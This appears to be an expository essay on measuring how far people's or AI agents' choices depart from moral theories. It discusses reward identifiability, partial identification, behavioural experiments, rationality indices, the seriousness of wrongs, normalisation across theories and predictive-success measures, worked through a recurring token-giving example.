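When an agent makes a series of decisions, some differences in reward never affect its choices. Suppose a volunteer enjoys arriving at a shelter and dislikes leaving it by exactly the same amount. If she values the future as much as the present, the two feelings cancel out over each visit, and she behaves like someone who has neither. In general, we can add

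γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ assigns any number to each situation and γ, which is less than 1, is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. Over a whole sequence of moves, the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting point. Every plan from that point gains or loses the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) confirms that this ambiguity also remains in a standard model of agents whose choices are partly random. Economists and machine-learning researchers usually remove it by adopting a convention that selects one of the possible reward functions. The convention makes the estimate unique, but it is no evidence that the agent has that particular goal.

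Random mistakes can actually help the observer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a common model in which

log(P(a)/P(b)) = Q(a) − Q(b),

where P(a) is the probability that the agent chooses a, and Q(a) is the total value to the agent of doing so, including later consequences. If someone gives three times as often as they refuse, giving is worth log 3, or about 1.1 units, more to them than refusing. If they always give, a flawless agent's record shows only that giving is worth more. This extra information depends on the model of mistakes being right, though.

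The total value Q also combines what agents want with what they believe and how patient they are. A donor may ignore an appeal because she doesn't care about the victims, doubts that the charity will reach them, or gives little weight to help that will arrive next year. An observer cannot tell which explanation is right from her choices alone. Researchers can sometimes use outside knowledge to settle one of the three factors. In tennis, for example, they can assume that a server wants to win the game and use the server's choices to estimate beliefs. This is harder when measuring someone's distance from a moral theory, because what the person wants is unknown.

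Reward functions that fit a person's choices equally well in one setting can make very different predictions in another. Suppose a donor supports a project that succeeds half the time, and her choices show that giving to it is worth 5 units to her on average. She might value success at 10 and failure at 0, or value both at 5, or want the project to fail and value success at 0 and failure at 10. If the chance of success rises to 90%, giving is worth 9 units to her in the first case, 5 in the second and 1 in the third. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the chances of outcomes change, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly may imply any values at all. The result holds only if rewards depend on the outcome as well as the act, as they do in any theory on which consequences matter.

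Other people's behaviour is part of the setting too. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which one player responds to another's strategy. Observing one fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to recover the responding player's reward. In some games, it isn't even enough to find a reward function that approximately predicts how that player would respond to other strategies. Similarly, someone who has met only cooperative partners has given no evidence of how they would treat a cheat.

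### Reporting a range

When the data don't determine a single answer, researchers often add assumptions to get one. The economist Charles Manski developed an alternative, partial identification, in which the researcher reports every value that the data and the stated assumptions allow.

Suppose an observer has seen Cal's gifts only at p = 1/2 and p = 1 and wants to know Cal's value shortfall over all three decisions. A value shortfall is how far a choice falls below the best available option on the theory's own scale, which for the sum-maximising theory is the total of the two payoffs.

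Cal's gifts of 0 at p = 1/2 and p = 1 both comply with the theory, so his shortfall is 0 in both cases. At p = 2, the best total is 120, and a gift of g tokens gives a total of 60 + g. His shortfall is therefore 60 − g, which may be anything from 0 to 60.

So his total shortfall is between 0 and 60. Watching him repeat the first two decisions a thousand times would not narrow this range, but seeing him give nothing at p = 2 fixes the shortfall at 60.

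Only some assumptions about Cal's motives narrow the range. If the observer assumes that Cal puts a fixed weight on the stranger's payoff, Cal's first two refusals allow any weight up to 1. He could still give everything or nothing at p = 2, so the range stays at 0 to 60. If the observer instead assumes that Cal follows the CES formula with the same ρ as Dee, 0.5, the two refusals imply that he is very selfish and would give at most one token at p = 2, which shrinks the range to between 59 and 60.

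This narrow range is correct for Cal but would be wrong for Eve. She makes the same two refusals but gives all 60 tokens at p = 2, so her true shortfall is 0. The precision comes from the formula, not from what the observer has seen. Without an independent reason to believe the formula, the observer should report the range of 0 to 60.

A wide range can still be enough to answer some questions. Cal's gifts at p = 1/2 and p = 1 are 40 and 30 tokens from what maximin requires, so his average distance from maximin over the three decisions must be between 23.3 and 36.7 tokens. Dee's average distance is 13.3, so she is closer to maximin than Cal, whatever he does at p = 2.

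Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate ranges of this kind for AI systems. They assume that the observer knows a system's goal, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer has watched it. In their example, the system chooses between two treatments. The observer wants to predict its choice for patients who also take a second drug, which brings their blood pressure to a particular level.

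In the existing data, 40% of patients have this blood pressure anyway. All of them do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure, so the system may believe anything about them. It could expect a success rate of 40% to 100% for treatment 1 and 20% to 80% for treatment 0, so the advantage it sees in treatment 1 is between −40 and 80 percentage points. Without any data, the range would be −100 to 100. The observations narrow it, but they don't show which treatment the system would choose.

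Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer cannot infer from behaviour alone whether a system believes its decisions are fair or harmful. This matters for any moral theory that takes an agent's beliefs into account, for example by excusing honest mistakes.

### Inferring motives from what groups choose

Many people making the same choice may give better evidence of their motives than one person does. An axiomatic approach from the theory of social choice supposes that everyone assesses the options twice, once by personal interests and once by moral reasons, and then chooses. An observer sees only the choices and has to judge how likely it is that personal interests explain them. The approach restricts the observer's beliefs in four main ways:

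- A given choice is equally likely to match personal interests whoever makes it.
- The observer treats the personal interests of different members of a group as independent of one another.
- Personal or moral motives must account for every choice.
- A group that chooses x over y does not strictly prefer y on either assessment.

Suppose ten people vote for a new hospital, and the observer thinks each has an 80% chance of gaining from it personally. If their interests are independent, the chance that all ten stand to gain is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. That leaves an 89% chance that moral reasons, rather than personal interests alone, explain the vote. Under a further axiom, the observer prefers outcomes that are less likely to result from a coincidence of personal interests, so a choice counts for more when a larger group makes it.

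This result depends mostly on the assumption of independence. If the ten voters are neighbours who live next to the proposed site, it may be that either all of them stand to gain or none do, in which case the chance that personal interests explain the vote stays near 80%. The axioms don't provide the 80% either, so the observer has to get it from somewhere else.

Applied to one person, the last restriction also excludes someone who votes for the hospital out of duty although the extra tax will cost them more than they gain. This voter strictly prefers the other option on personal grounds, so the observer must treat their vote as impossible, even though choosing against one's own interests would be strong evidence of a moral motive. The approach is therefore better suited to judging how much moral weight a group's choice deserves than to measuring how far any member is from a moral theory.

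### Changing the circumstances

An experimenter, unlike an ordinary observer, can change the situation so that two motives lead to different choices. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) did this by letting people avoid finding out how their choice affected someone else. In the baseline version, people chose between $5 each for themselves and another person, or $6 for themselves and $1 for the other person. Most chose the even split.

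In another version, the person still got $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but didn't know the other person's payoffs. These were equally likely to be the original ones or swapped, with the other person getting $5 from the $6 option and $1 from the $5 option. The person could press a button to find out for free. Anybody who cared about the other person's payoff had a reason to press it, but many people did not, and they mostly took the $6. When the payoffs were the original ones, fewer people chose the even split than in the original version. Dana and his co-authors concluded that many people who share do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

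Some people may have skipped the button out of haste, and different people took part in the two versions, so the experiment doesn't show which of the people who split the money evenly in the ordinary version cared about the other person. Still, the rate of even splits in that version overstates how many people would go to any trouble to treat others fairly.

The experiment also complicates measures based on acts. For someone who has not pressed the button, the expected total for the two people is 6 + 3 = $9 with the $6 option and 5 + 3 = $8 with the $5 option. Taking the $6 is therefore right under the sum-maximising theory, if acts are judged by their expected results. But someone who pressed the button could choose a total of $10 in one case and $11 in the other, for an average of $10.50. An observer who scored only the final choice would miss the departure from the theory, which is the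 decision not to press the button. That decision lowers the total by $1.50 on average.

Another way to test a motive is to make it harder to act on. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who volunteers for a charity to impress a date. Organisers could lengthen the shifts, or send the date to work elsewhere, and see whether the volunteer carries on. Mao and colleagues tried the first approach on artificial agents that learn by trial and error.

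Their agents live on a grid with trees and shrubs that bear red and yellow fruit. The tall agent can reach and eat any of the fruit. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit and can't reach the trees, so it sometimes needs the tall agent to pick a yellow fruit and drop it. The experimenters made helping harder by putting a desert between the yellow fruit and the red, so the tall agent has to cross an area with nothing to eat in order to help.

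Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, A, B and C, to care about the short agent to different degrees. Each tall agent's reward was its reward from eating minus β times the amount by which its recent reward exceeded the short agent's. Nothing was subtracted when the tall agent was behind. β was 0.75 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. The agents trained with deserts up to 15 cells wide, and the experimenters then counted how often they helped when the desert was up to 20 cells wide.

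Agent A consistently helped more than B as the cost rose, and C stopped helping as soon as there was any extra cost. The test therefore ranked the agents in the order of their β values, which the experimenters had set. The result is encouraging, though it comes from only three agents.

An agent may also persist because it is generally slow to adapt. To rule this out, Mao and colleagues proposed checking whether the agents do less of a morally neutral activity when it requires them to give up more. They did not run this check, so they said they could not yet draw any conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. They also doubted that the agents would behave differently if the short agent were removed, leaving nobody to help.

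Even with the check, the test would measure how strong a motive is but not identify it. In the token example, raising the cost of helping means lowering p. A giver with a fixed weight a on the stranger's payoff stops giving when p falls below 1/a, so the stopping point reveals a. But a may reflect sympathy, a sense of duty or hope of praise. Similarly, a volunteer who badly wants to impress a date may put up with very long shifts. Sending the date elsewhere would test that motive better. Agent A's reward function likewise gives it a reason to help only when it is ahead, so the experimenters would have had to watch it when it was behind to distinguish it from an altruist.

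Experiments can also test whether a person's motives stay the same from one task to the next. In *Ends versus Means*, Roland Bénabou, Armin Falk and Luca Henkel (2024) gave people several decisions in which the choice with the best consequences conflicted with a duty or rule. One was a real-stakes version of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Many people rejected the choice with the best consequences, but those who did so in one task did not reliably do so in another. In particular, people's choices in the trolley problem did not predict their choices in the other tasks.

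An observer who sorted people into Kantians and utilitarians by their answer to the trolley problem would therefore have learned little about how they would act elsewhere. People were much more consistent in tasks that asked how much they would sacrifice for others. Similarly, Bruhin and colleagues successfully predicted behaviour from estimates of how much people cared about a partner's payoff. It seems easier to measure how much people care about others than to identify a general moral theory that they follow.

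### Asking people which theory they hold

A researcher can ask people which moral theory they hold instead of inferring it from their choices. Their answers might even distinguish between theories that permit exactly the same acts, which no record of conduct can do. However, most people don't know the philosophical names for their views.

In a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, Seakgwa (2024) tested three tools for working out people's moral theories from their answers to simpler questions. The tools were meant for machines whose users choose which moral theory the machine follows. The first used questionnaires from moral psychology, the second used questions about values in short scenarios, and the third used choices between principles in thought experiments. The possible results were utilitarianism,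 deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), egoism and divine command theory (on which an act is right if God commands it).

To check the results, Seakgwa asked participants to rate a plain statement of each theory and to judge seven new scenarios. If a tool worked, people with a high utilitarian score should have agreed with the statement of utilitarianism and judged the scenarios as that theory implies. Forty people began the study, but 20 completed it. Three had used the questionnaires, nine the scenarios about values and eight the thought experiments.

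The tools performed poorly. Only two of the 24 correlations between their scores and the checks were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one at the usual threshold. One of the two was based on only the three people who used the questionnaires. Some correlations had the wrong sign. One participant, whom the scenario tool classed as a deontologist, rated the statement of deontology 2 out of 5 and the statement of divine command theory 5 out of 5.

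The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real relationship. Seakgwa calculated that groups of eight or nine could detect only correlations of about 0.9, and that three people were too few even for that. Programming errors also lost some answers. The results therefore don't show that such tools cannot work.

A more informative comparison used all 20 participants. Seakgwa checked whether people who agreed with the statement of a theory also judged the new scenarios as that theory would. The correlation was 0.67 for divine command theory and 0.44 for egoism, but only 0.04 for deontology and −0.04 for utilitarianism. A sample of 20 would probably have revealed a correlation of 0.6 or more, so a strong relationship is unlikely for the last two theories. The scenarios may have been poor tests, since most theories had only one or two. Or most people may not have a single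 moral theory, as the developers of one of the questionnaires had already argued after finding low correlations in a much larger sample.

Two of the participants specialised in moral philosophy. The tools classed both as utilitarians, which roughly matched their own descriptions: one was probably a permissive kind of rule utilitarian, and the other combined utilitarianism with virtue ethics and an ethics of care. The tools may work better for people who have already thought about which theory they hold, but two people are too few to tell.

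## Which departures should count for more

A complete record of Ana's and Ben's gifts doesn't settle which of them is closer to the sum-maximising theory. Ana gives 10 tokens at p = 1/2, where the theory requires 0, and 50 at p = 2, where it requires 60. Ben departs from the theory only at p = 2, where he gives 20. An observer who counts violations will therefore judge Ben closer.

Ana departs less than Ben in token distance, as before, and also in value shortfall. At p = 1/2 her gift lowers the sum of the two payoffs from 60 to 55, and at p = 2 her choice gives a sum of 110 instead of 120, so her total shortfall is 15. Ben's choice at p = 2 gives a sum of 80 instead of 120, so his shortfall is 40.

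| Departure from the sum-maximising theory | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situations with an impermissible gift | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tokens from the nearest permitted gift | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Value shortfall | 15 | 40 | 60 | 30 |

Counting violations puts even Cal, who never gives anything, ahead of Ana. Ben and Dee each misplace 40 tokens, but Dee has the smaller shortfall because half of hers are at p = 1/2, where each misplaced token adds only half a unit to the shortfall.

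### Counting the better options

A theory may rank options without specifying how much better one is than another. For such cases, Apesteguia and Ballester's *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015) offers the swaps index. For each choice, the observer counts the available options that rank above the chosen one, then adds up these counts, weighting each choice by how often it occurs. The index is named after the swaps needed to rank the chosen option first among those available.

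At p = 1/2, the ten gifts from 0 to 9 rank above Ana's, and at p = 2, the ten gifts from 51 to 60 rank above hers, so her total is 20 swaps. Ben's is 40. These totals equal the distances in tokens only because the possible gifts are one token apart and are ranked by size.

Removing options that neither person chose can reverse the result. Suppose the form at p = 2 offered only gifts of 0, 20, 50 and 60. Ana could still give 50 and Ben 20, but now one option ranks above hers and two rank above his. Ana's total falls to 11 swaps and Ben's to 2, so Ben is now closer. Their value shortfalls remain 15 and 40.

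The index also treats every step down the ranking as equally large. If a rescuer can save 100 people, 99 or nobody, saving 99 is one swap from the best option and saving nobody is two, although the first falls short by 1 life and the second by 100. Apesteguia and Ballester derive their index from seven properties, including that relabelling the options must not change the result. That is reasonable when an observer has only a ranking, but a utilitarian also knows how many lives separate the options.

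### The share of the budget that would have been enough

The economists Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian measured departures by how much of a budget a person could have done without. At p = 2, someone with m tokens can produce a total payoff of 2m by giving them all away. Ana could therefore have produced her total of 110 with 55 of her 60 tokens, so her efficiency is 55/60, or 92%. Ben could have produced his total of 80 with 40 of his 60 tokens, so his is 67%. At p = 1/2, the highest total someone can produce with m tokens is m, by keeping them all. Ana's efficiency is again 92%, and Ben's is 100%.

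Afriat's index depends on a person's worst decision, which wastes 8.3% of the budget for Ana and 33.3% for Ben. One version of Varian's index averages the waste over all decisions, which gives 5.6% for Ana and 11.1% for Ben. Dee wastes 16.7% at p = 1/2 and again at p = 2, so her average equals Ben's, but her worst decision wastes less than his. Afriat's index ignores repetition, so someone who wastes a third of a budget once gets the same score as someone who does it a hundred times.

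Percentages also hide how much is at stake. If the seriousness of a wrong act depends on the share of a duty left undone, giving a child one sweet instead of two (50% undone) is worse than saving six people instead of ten (40% undone). Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, finds this unacceptable. Under a theory in which total welfare matters, the observer has a reason to use the absolute shortfall. The share is more useful for comparing how well two donors used budgets of very different sizes.

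### Departing from a theory and departing from every goal

Economists developed these indices to find out whether a person's choices fit any consistent goal at all. Apesteguia and Ballester therefore search through every possible ranking P of the options and keep the one that needs the fewest swaps:

I = min over P of Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a),

where f(A, a) is the share of the record in which the person chooses a from the menu A. An observer who wants the distance from a moral theory doesn't search, because the theory supplies the ranking.

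Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee are all consistent, so the search gives each a 0. Cal's gifts, for example, fit a ranking by his own payoff. Suppose someone else faces the decision at p = 2 twice, giving 60 tokens the first time and 59 the second. No ranking without ties can put both gifts first, so this person is inconsistent, but only one token away from the sum-maximising theory.

Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2014), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, split the misfit between a person's choices and the kind of goal an observer proposes into two parts. Inconsistency is the misfit that would remain whatever goal the observer proposed, and misspecification is the extra misfit from proposing this particular kind. Ana's distance from the theory is all misspecification, because her gifts fit another goal exactly. For the person who gave 60 and then 59, the distance is all inconsistency, because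 no other strict ranking fits better. Two people can therefore be equally far from a theory even though one consistently pursues a different goal and the other pursues the theory's goal inconsistently.

Reversals like the one between Ana and Ben occur in real data. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed an experiment in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 chose between bundles of two goods from 11 menus. Seventy were fully consistent. Discarding two choices was enough to make one of the others consistent, while another required discarding three. But the first person's choices needed five swaps and the second's only three, so counting discarded choices and counting swaps rank the two people in opposite orders. Such reversals were uncommon, and the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.97 among the 58 inconsistent people. The correlation between the swaps index and Afriat's index was only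 0.51.

Searching over goals also makes it harder to find an index that is both accurate and smooth. An index is accurate if only data that fit exactly get a perfect score. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) finds that the index that counts discarded choices is accurate but can jump when a choice changes slightly, while Afriat's and Varian's indices change smoothly but are not accurate. When the sum-maximising theory is fixed in advance, the value shortfall has both properties, since it changes smoothly with the gift and is 0 only when the gift is permissible.

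### Theories with a scale of better and worse

The sum-maximising theory judges gifts by their total payoff, so a shortfall of 40 is worse than one of 15. It also forbids any gift that falls short of the maximum. A more lenient consequentialist theory could use the same measure but permit any gift that achieves at least 90% of the best possible total. Ana would then comply in every situation, since she reaches 92% at both p = 1/2 and p = 2, while Ben would still fail at p = 2, where he reaches 67%. Ana's violation count would fall from 2 to 0 and Ben's would stay at 1, although their gifts would be the same.

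Alastair Norcross, in *Morality by Degrees* (2020), argues that consequentialists should not draw a line between right and wrong acts. On his scalar view, the basic moral facts are about how much better or worse one act is than another, and no further fact makes the best act a requirement. At p = 2, raising a gift from 59 tokens to 60 adds one unit to the total, as does raising it from 30 to 31, but under the maximising theory only the first increase changes the act from wrong to right.

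If Norcross is right, a consequentialist theory has no permissible set R(K), so there are no violations to count. The observer can still compare what people achieved. Ana's gifts produce a total of 225 over the three decisions and Ben's produce 200, so Ana does better by 25. The difference is the same whether the observer measures from the best possible total of 240 or from the 180 that each would have produced by keeping everything, so perfect conduct is only one possible starting point.

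One objection is that people need to know what they must do and when blame is appropriate, which a list of comparisons doesn't tell them. Norcross replies that blame and responsibility are important but derivative. For instance, a utilitarian can ask whether blaming Ben would do any good without first deciding whether he acted wrongly.

Norcross also proposes that when people call an act right, they mean roughly that it is at least as good as some alternative the conversation has made relevant. Ben's gift of 20 at p = 2 is then right in a conversation about people who give nothing, and wrong in one about people who give everything. One objection is that Norcross has brought back the line he wanted to remove, and that his view now hardly differs from one that requires the best act or a good enough one. He denies this. Either way, violation counts still don't work as a measure of Ben's conduct,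 because his count would change with the conversation even if his gifts stayed the same.

### How serious a wrong is

Theories of duty often only separate permitted acts from forbidden ones. A ban on lying, for example, forbids every lie without grading them, so an observer who wants to measure how far behaviour departs from the theory has to add an account of how serious each wrong is.

Hurka argues that some theories leave no room for some wrongs to be more serious than others. One of Kant's tests forbids acting on a principle if a world in which everyone acted on it would be self-contradictory. Self-contradiction has no degrees, so on this test a lying promise to have lunch is as serious as murder. Hurka thinks that making all wrongs equal counts against a theory. Some Stoics accepted that all wrongs are equal, and for them a count of violations would be the right measure.

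Hurka's own account starts from W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, which are considerations that count for or against an act and can outweigh one another. Hurka grants that one act can't be more wrong than another, but holds that the duties behind the verdict can differ in strength. He compares this to two people who are both over six feet tall, one by an inch and the other by ten.

On what Hurka calls the absolute strength view, the seriousness of a wrong depends only on the strength of the duty the act violates. On the gap view, the observer subtracts the strength of any duty the act fulfils from the strength of the duty it violates. Suppose you ought to save ten people from drowning but save only six to avoid missing a television programme. The absolute strength view treats this as no better than saving nobody. The gap view counts only the four people you failed to save, which seems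 right to Hurka for duties to do good.

Hurka is less sure that the gap view suits duties not to harm. If a doctor may kill one person to use the organs for others only when this saves at least 20 lives, the duty not to kill is as strong as the duty to save 20 people. When a doctor kills one person to save five, the gap view reduces the seriousness of the killing by a quarter, which strikes Hurka as too much. But the absolute strength view makes no reduction even for a doctor who saves 19. He therefore suggests combining the two views. If they are weighted equally and seriousness is measured in units of one life not saved, the results are as follows.

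| Lives saved by killing one person | Absolute strength | Gap | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |

Motives could distort these judgements, since a doctor who kills to save more people may seem kinder than one who kills to save fewer. Hurka controls for this by imagining that all the doctors kill only for money, and he still finds killing one person to save five less serious than killing one person to save two. An observer who can't see motives can therefore use his account.

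The mixed view implies an awkward jump at the threshold. Saving 19 people leaves a wrong of 10.5, but saving 20 leaves none. Derek Parfit described a killing that falls just short of the threshold as only slightly wrong, which fits the gap view better. Hurka defends the jump by holding that crossing into wrongness matters in itself when the duty is not to harm. Because of the jump, an observer who is slightly unsure where the threshold lies can be very unsure how far an act departs from the theory.

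Another objection is that the account needs numbers for the strengths of duties, and Hurka claims only that our intuitions supply rough ones. A further objection is that a theory may build exceptions into its duties, such as "do not kill except to save at least 20 people". Killing one person to save five and killing one to save two violate this duty equally, so the theory can't rank one as worse than the other. Hurka concedes that others may not share his intuitions, and says he has no decisive argument against using the gap view everywhere.

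This disagreement affects whether Ana or Ben counts as closer to a theory. A theory could give the same verdicts as the sum-maximising theory and base them on a duty not to waste tokens at p = 1/2 and a duty to help at p = 2. Ana violates both duties and Ben violates only the duty to help, so Ben is closer on the absolute strength view, however strong each duty is. On the gap view, the observer gives credit for partial fulfilment, so Ana can be closer.

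Suppose each duty is as strong as the largest loss it could prevent, which is 30 at p = 1/2 and 60 at p = 2. The absolute strengths add up to 90 for Ana and 60 for Ben, and the gaps add up to 15 for Ana and 40 for Ben. Weighting the two totals equally gives 52.5 for Ana and 50 for Ben, so Ben is slightly closer. Ana is closer if the gaps get more than about 55% of the weight.

### Closer to one theory than to another

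Comparing one person's distances from two theories is harder still. Ben falls 40 short on the sum-maximising theory's scale, which is total payoff. Maximin's scale is the worse-off person's payoff, and Ben falls short on it only at p = 1/2, where he leaves the stranger with 0 instead of 20. These figures don't show that he is twice as close to maximin, because neither theory specifies how much lost total payoff is as bad as a given loss to the worse-off person. Distances in tokens, which put Ben equally far from both theories, avoid this mismatch of units but ignore how much a misplaced token matters under each theory.

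MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, examine ways of putting moral theories on a common scale for someone who is unsure which theory is true and wants to weight each theory's assessment of an act by the probability that the theory is correct. Range normalisation rescales each theory's values so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every theory. Variance normalisation equalises the variance, the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. MacAskill and colleagues call either method narrow when an observer applies it to each situation separately and broad when the observer applies it to all situations together.

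In the narrow version with the range, Ben's shortfall of 40 at p = 2 is 2/3 of the range, since the possible totals run from 60 to 120. At p = 1/2, the worse-off person's payoff can be anything from 0 to 20, and Ben's choice leaves it at 0, so he is a full range away from maximin. In the broad version, the observer averages the ranges over the three situations. The ranges are 30, 0 and 60 for the sum-maximising theory and 20, 30 and 40 for maximin, and both sets average 30. Ben's distance is then 40/30 from the sum-maximising theory and 20/30 from maximin. To use variance instead of the range, the observer divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, counting all 61 gifts equally.

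| Ben's shortfall | From the sum-maximising theory | From maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 0.67 | 1 |
| Broad range | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Narrow variance | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Broad variance | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Ben is closer to the sum-maximising theory on both narrow versions, and closer to maximin on both broad ones.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer the broad version. Under the narrow version, no decision can matter more to a theory than any other, although a white lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. The narrow version can also lead to circular advice, recommending A over B, B over C, and C over A. But the broad version requires a list of the situations the agent might face and a probability for each. Ben's figures assume the three values of p are equally likely, and other probabilities would change them.

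Scaling by range and scaling by variance can also give opposite results. Suppose an agent has 100 options, half of them lies. One honest option prevents a famine, one option causes a famine, and the other 98 affect nobody's welfare. A ban on lying scores every honest option 0 and every lie −1. A welfare theory scores preventing the famine 1, causing it −1 and everything else 0. The agent tells a lie that affects nobody, which is 1 below the best option on each theory. Dividing by the range puts the agent 1 away from the ban and 1/2 away from the welfare theory, so the agent is closer to the welfare theory. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the ban and about 0.14 for the welfare theory, gives distances of 2 and 7.1, so the agent is closer to the ban.

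MacAskill and colleagues reject range normalisation because of cases like that of Sophie, a hypothetical person. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. Range normalisation treats one lie under the ban as being as bad as a fall from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom. Sophie would then have to tell a murderer the truth even if a lie would save her family.

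They also offer a geometric argument. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on a decision, so one can measure a theory's influence by its distance from complete indifference. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values, which supports variance normalisation. Measuring distance by the largest difference on any single option supports range normalisation instead. They regard straight-line distance as more natural but not obviously correct, so the argument partly depends on the choice of metric.

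Range normalisation treats the difference between the best and worst options as equally important in every theory, regardless of the options in between. A single catastrophic option that nobody would choose can therefore make all other departures look small. Variance normalisation depends on how the observer counts options. Listing one harmless option as a thousand slightly different ones lowers the standard deviation and makes the same shortfall look larger.

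Both methods also assume that each theory supplies numerical distances between options. For theories that only rank options, Leicht (2023) suggests in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* making all the steps equal, so that an obligatory act is as far above a permissible one as a permissible act is above a forbidden one. This gives the observer numbers to use, but the equal spacing is Leicht's convention and not part of the theory.

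The case for normalisation also rests on a principle of equal say, to which MacAskill and colleagues appeal and which holds that theories equally likely to be true should have equal influence over a decision. An observer measuring Ben's conduct is not dividing influence among theories, and so may not share the purpose behind the principle. MacAskill and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. Unless some other fact settles that comparison, "Ben is closer to maximin" has a definite meaning only once the observer has named a normalisation and a set of situations.

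Some comparisons don't need a common scale. Rescaling a theory can't change which of two people falls further short of it, so Ana's total shortfall from the sum-maximising theory is still smaller than Ben's on either broad version. A shortfall of 0 also stays 0 on any scale. Someone who gives 0, 0 and 60 tokens complies fully with the sum-maximising theory but falls short of maximin in all three situations, so they are closer to the sum-maximising theory under every normalisation.

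## When a small distance is evidence of conformity

All four people in the token example comply perfectly with a ban on lying, because no gift of tokens is a lie. We therefore can't tell from their record whether they are honest. A small distance is evidence that someone conforms to a theory only if a person who didn't conform would probably have been further from it.

Economists meet the same difficulty when they test whether shoppers choose consistently. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, note that when data pass such a test, it is hard to know whether the theory has succeeded or almost any data would have passed. Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal make the same point about any model that predicts a set of outcomes. A larger set is more likely to contain the actual outcome, so they judge a model by its precision as well as its error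 rate.

### Hits minus the share of permitted options

The economist Reinhard Selten and a colleague introduced a measure that combines the two in 1983, to compare theories of how groups form coalitions and divide the proceeds. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, writes it as

m = r − a,

where r is the hit rate, the share of observations that fall inside the set the theory predicts, and a is the area, the size of that set relative to all possible outcomes. Someone who picks every option equally often hits the set at a rate of a, so their expected score is 0. The ban on lying also scores 0 in the token example, since r and a are both 1.

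Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, calculate the area separately for each set of options and then average the results. They apply the measure to rules for judging which option is best for a person whose choices are inconsistent, so it has already been used on something other than a theory of behaviour.

With whole-token gifts, the sum-maximising theory permits 1 of the 61 options at p = 1/2, all 61 at p = 1, and 1 at p = 2. The permitted share of options averages 0.344 across the three situations. Ben and Cal make a permitted gift in two situations out of three, so each scores 0.667 − 0.344 = 0.32. Ana and Dee do so only at p = 1, where they couldn't have failed, and they each score −0.01. Someone who complied every time would score 0.66.

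Ben's gifts also conform to maximin in two of the three situations, but his score for maximin is 0.65. Maximin permits only one gift in each situation, so conforming twice by luck is much less likely.

Selten also examined the ratio r/a and the fraction (r − a)/(1 − a), and showed that a set of plausible axioms singles out the difference r − a. The ratio can favour a theory that is precise but nearly always wrong. If a theory permits 1 option in 61 and is right 5% of the time, its ratio is about 3. A theory that permits half the options and is always right has a ratio of 2. When an observer compares several people under one theory, the choice of measure doesn't affect their order, because a is the same for everyone and all three measures rise with r.

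The area depends on how finely the form divides the options. If people could give only 0, 30 or 60 tokens, the average share would be 0.56 and Cal's score would drop to 0.11 for the same gifts. If they could give any fraction of a token, a theory that required one exact gift would have an area of zero, whatever gift it required. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, uses distances because the area can't show which of two such theories is harder to satisfy.

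### Cal beats chance on hits and loses on value

Value shortfall also has a random-choice baseline. A person who picks each gift equally often gives 30 tokens on average, so their expected shortfall is 15 units at p = 1/2 and 30 at p = 2, or 45 in total. It would still be 45 if the form offered only gifts of 0, 30 and 60 tokens.

| | Hit rate minus area | Value shortfall | Random choosers who do at least as well on value |
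|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.01 | 15 | 7% |
| Ben | 0.32 | 40 | 42% |
| Cal | 0.32 | 60 | 75% |
| Dee | −0.01 | 30 | 26% |

Cal does better than chance on hits and worse than chance on value. At p = 1/2 he makes the one permitted gift, which a random chooser makes only once in 61 tries. At p = 2 he gives 0 and misses, but a random chooser nearly always misses too, so the miss barely affects how his hit rate compares with chance. The hit rate also counts his gift of 0 the same as a gift of 59. His value shortfall is 15 units smaller than the random chooser's at p = 1/2 but 30 units larger at p = 2, because 0 is the worst gift available there.

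Ana, by contrast, misses both demanding targets but lands close to them. The two columns therefore rank her and Cal in opposite orders, as violation counts and value shortfalls did before. A report should include both columns, each next to what random choice would have produced.

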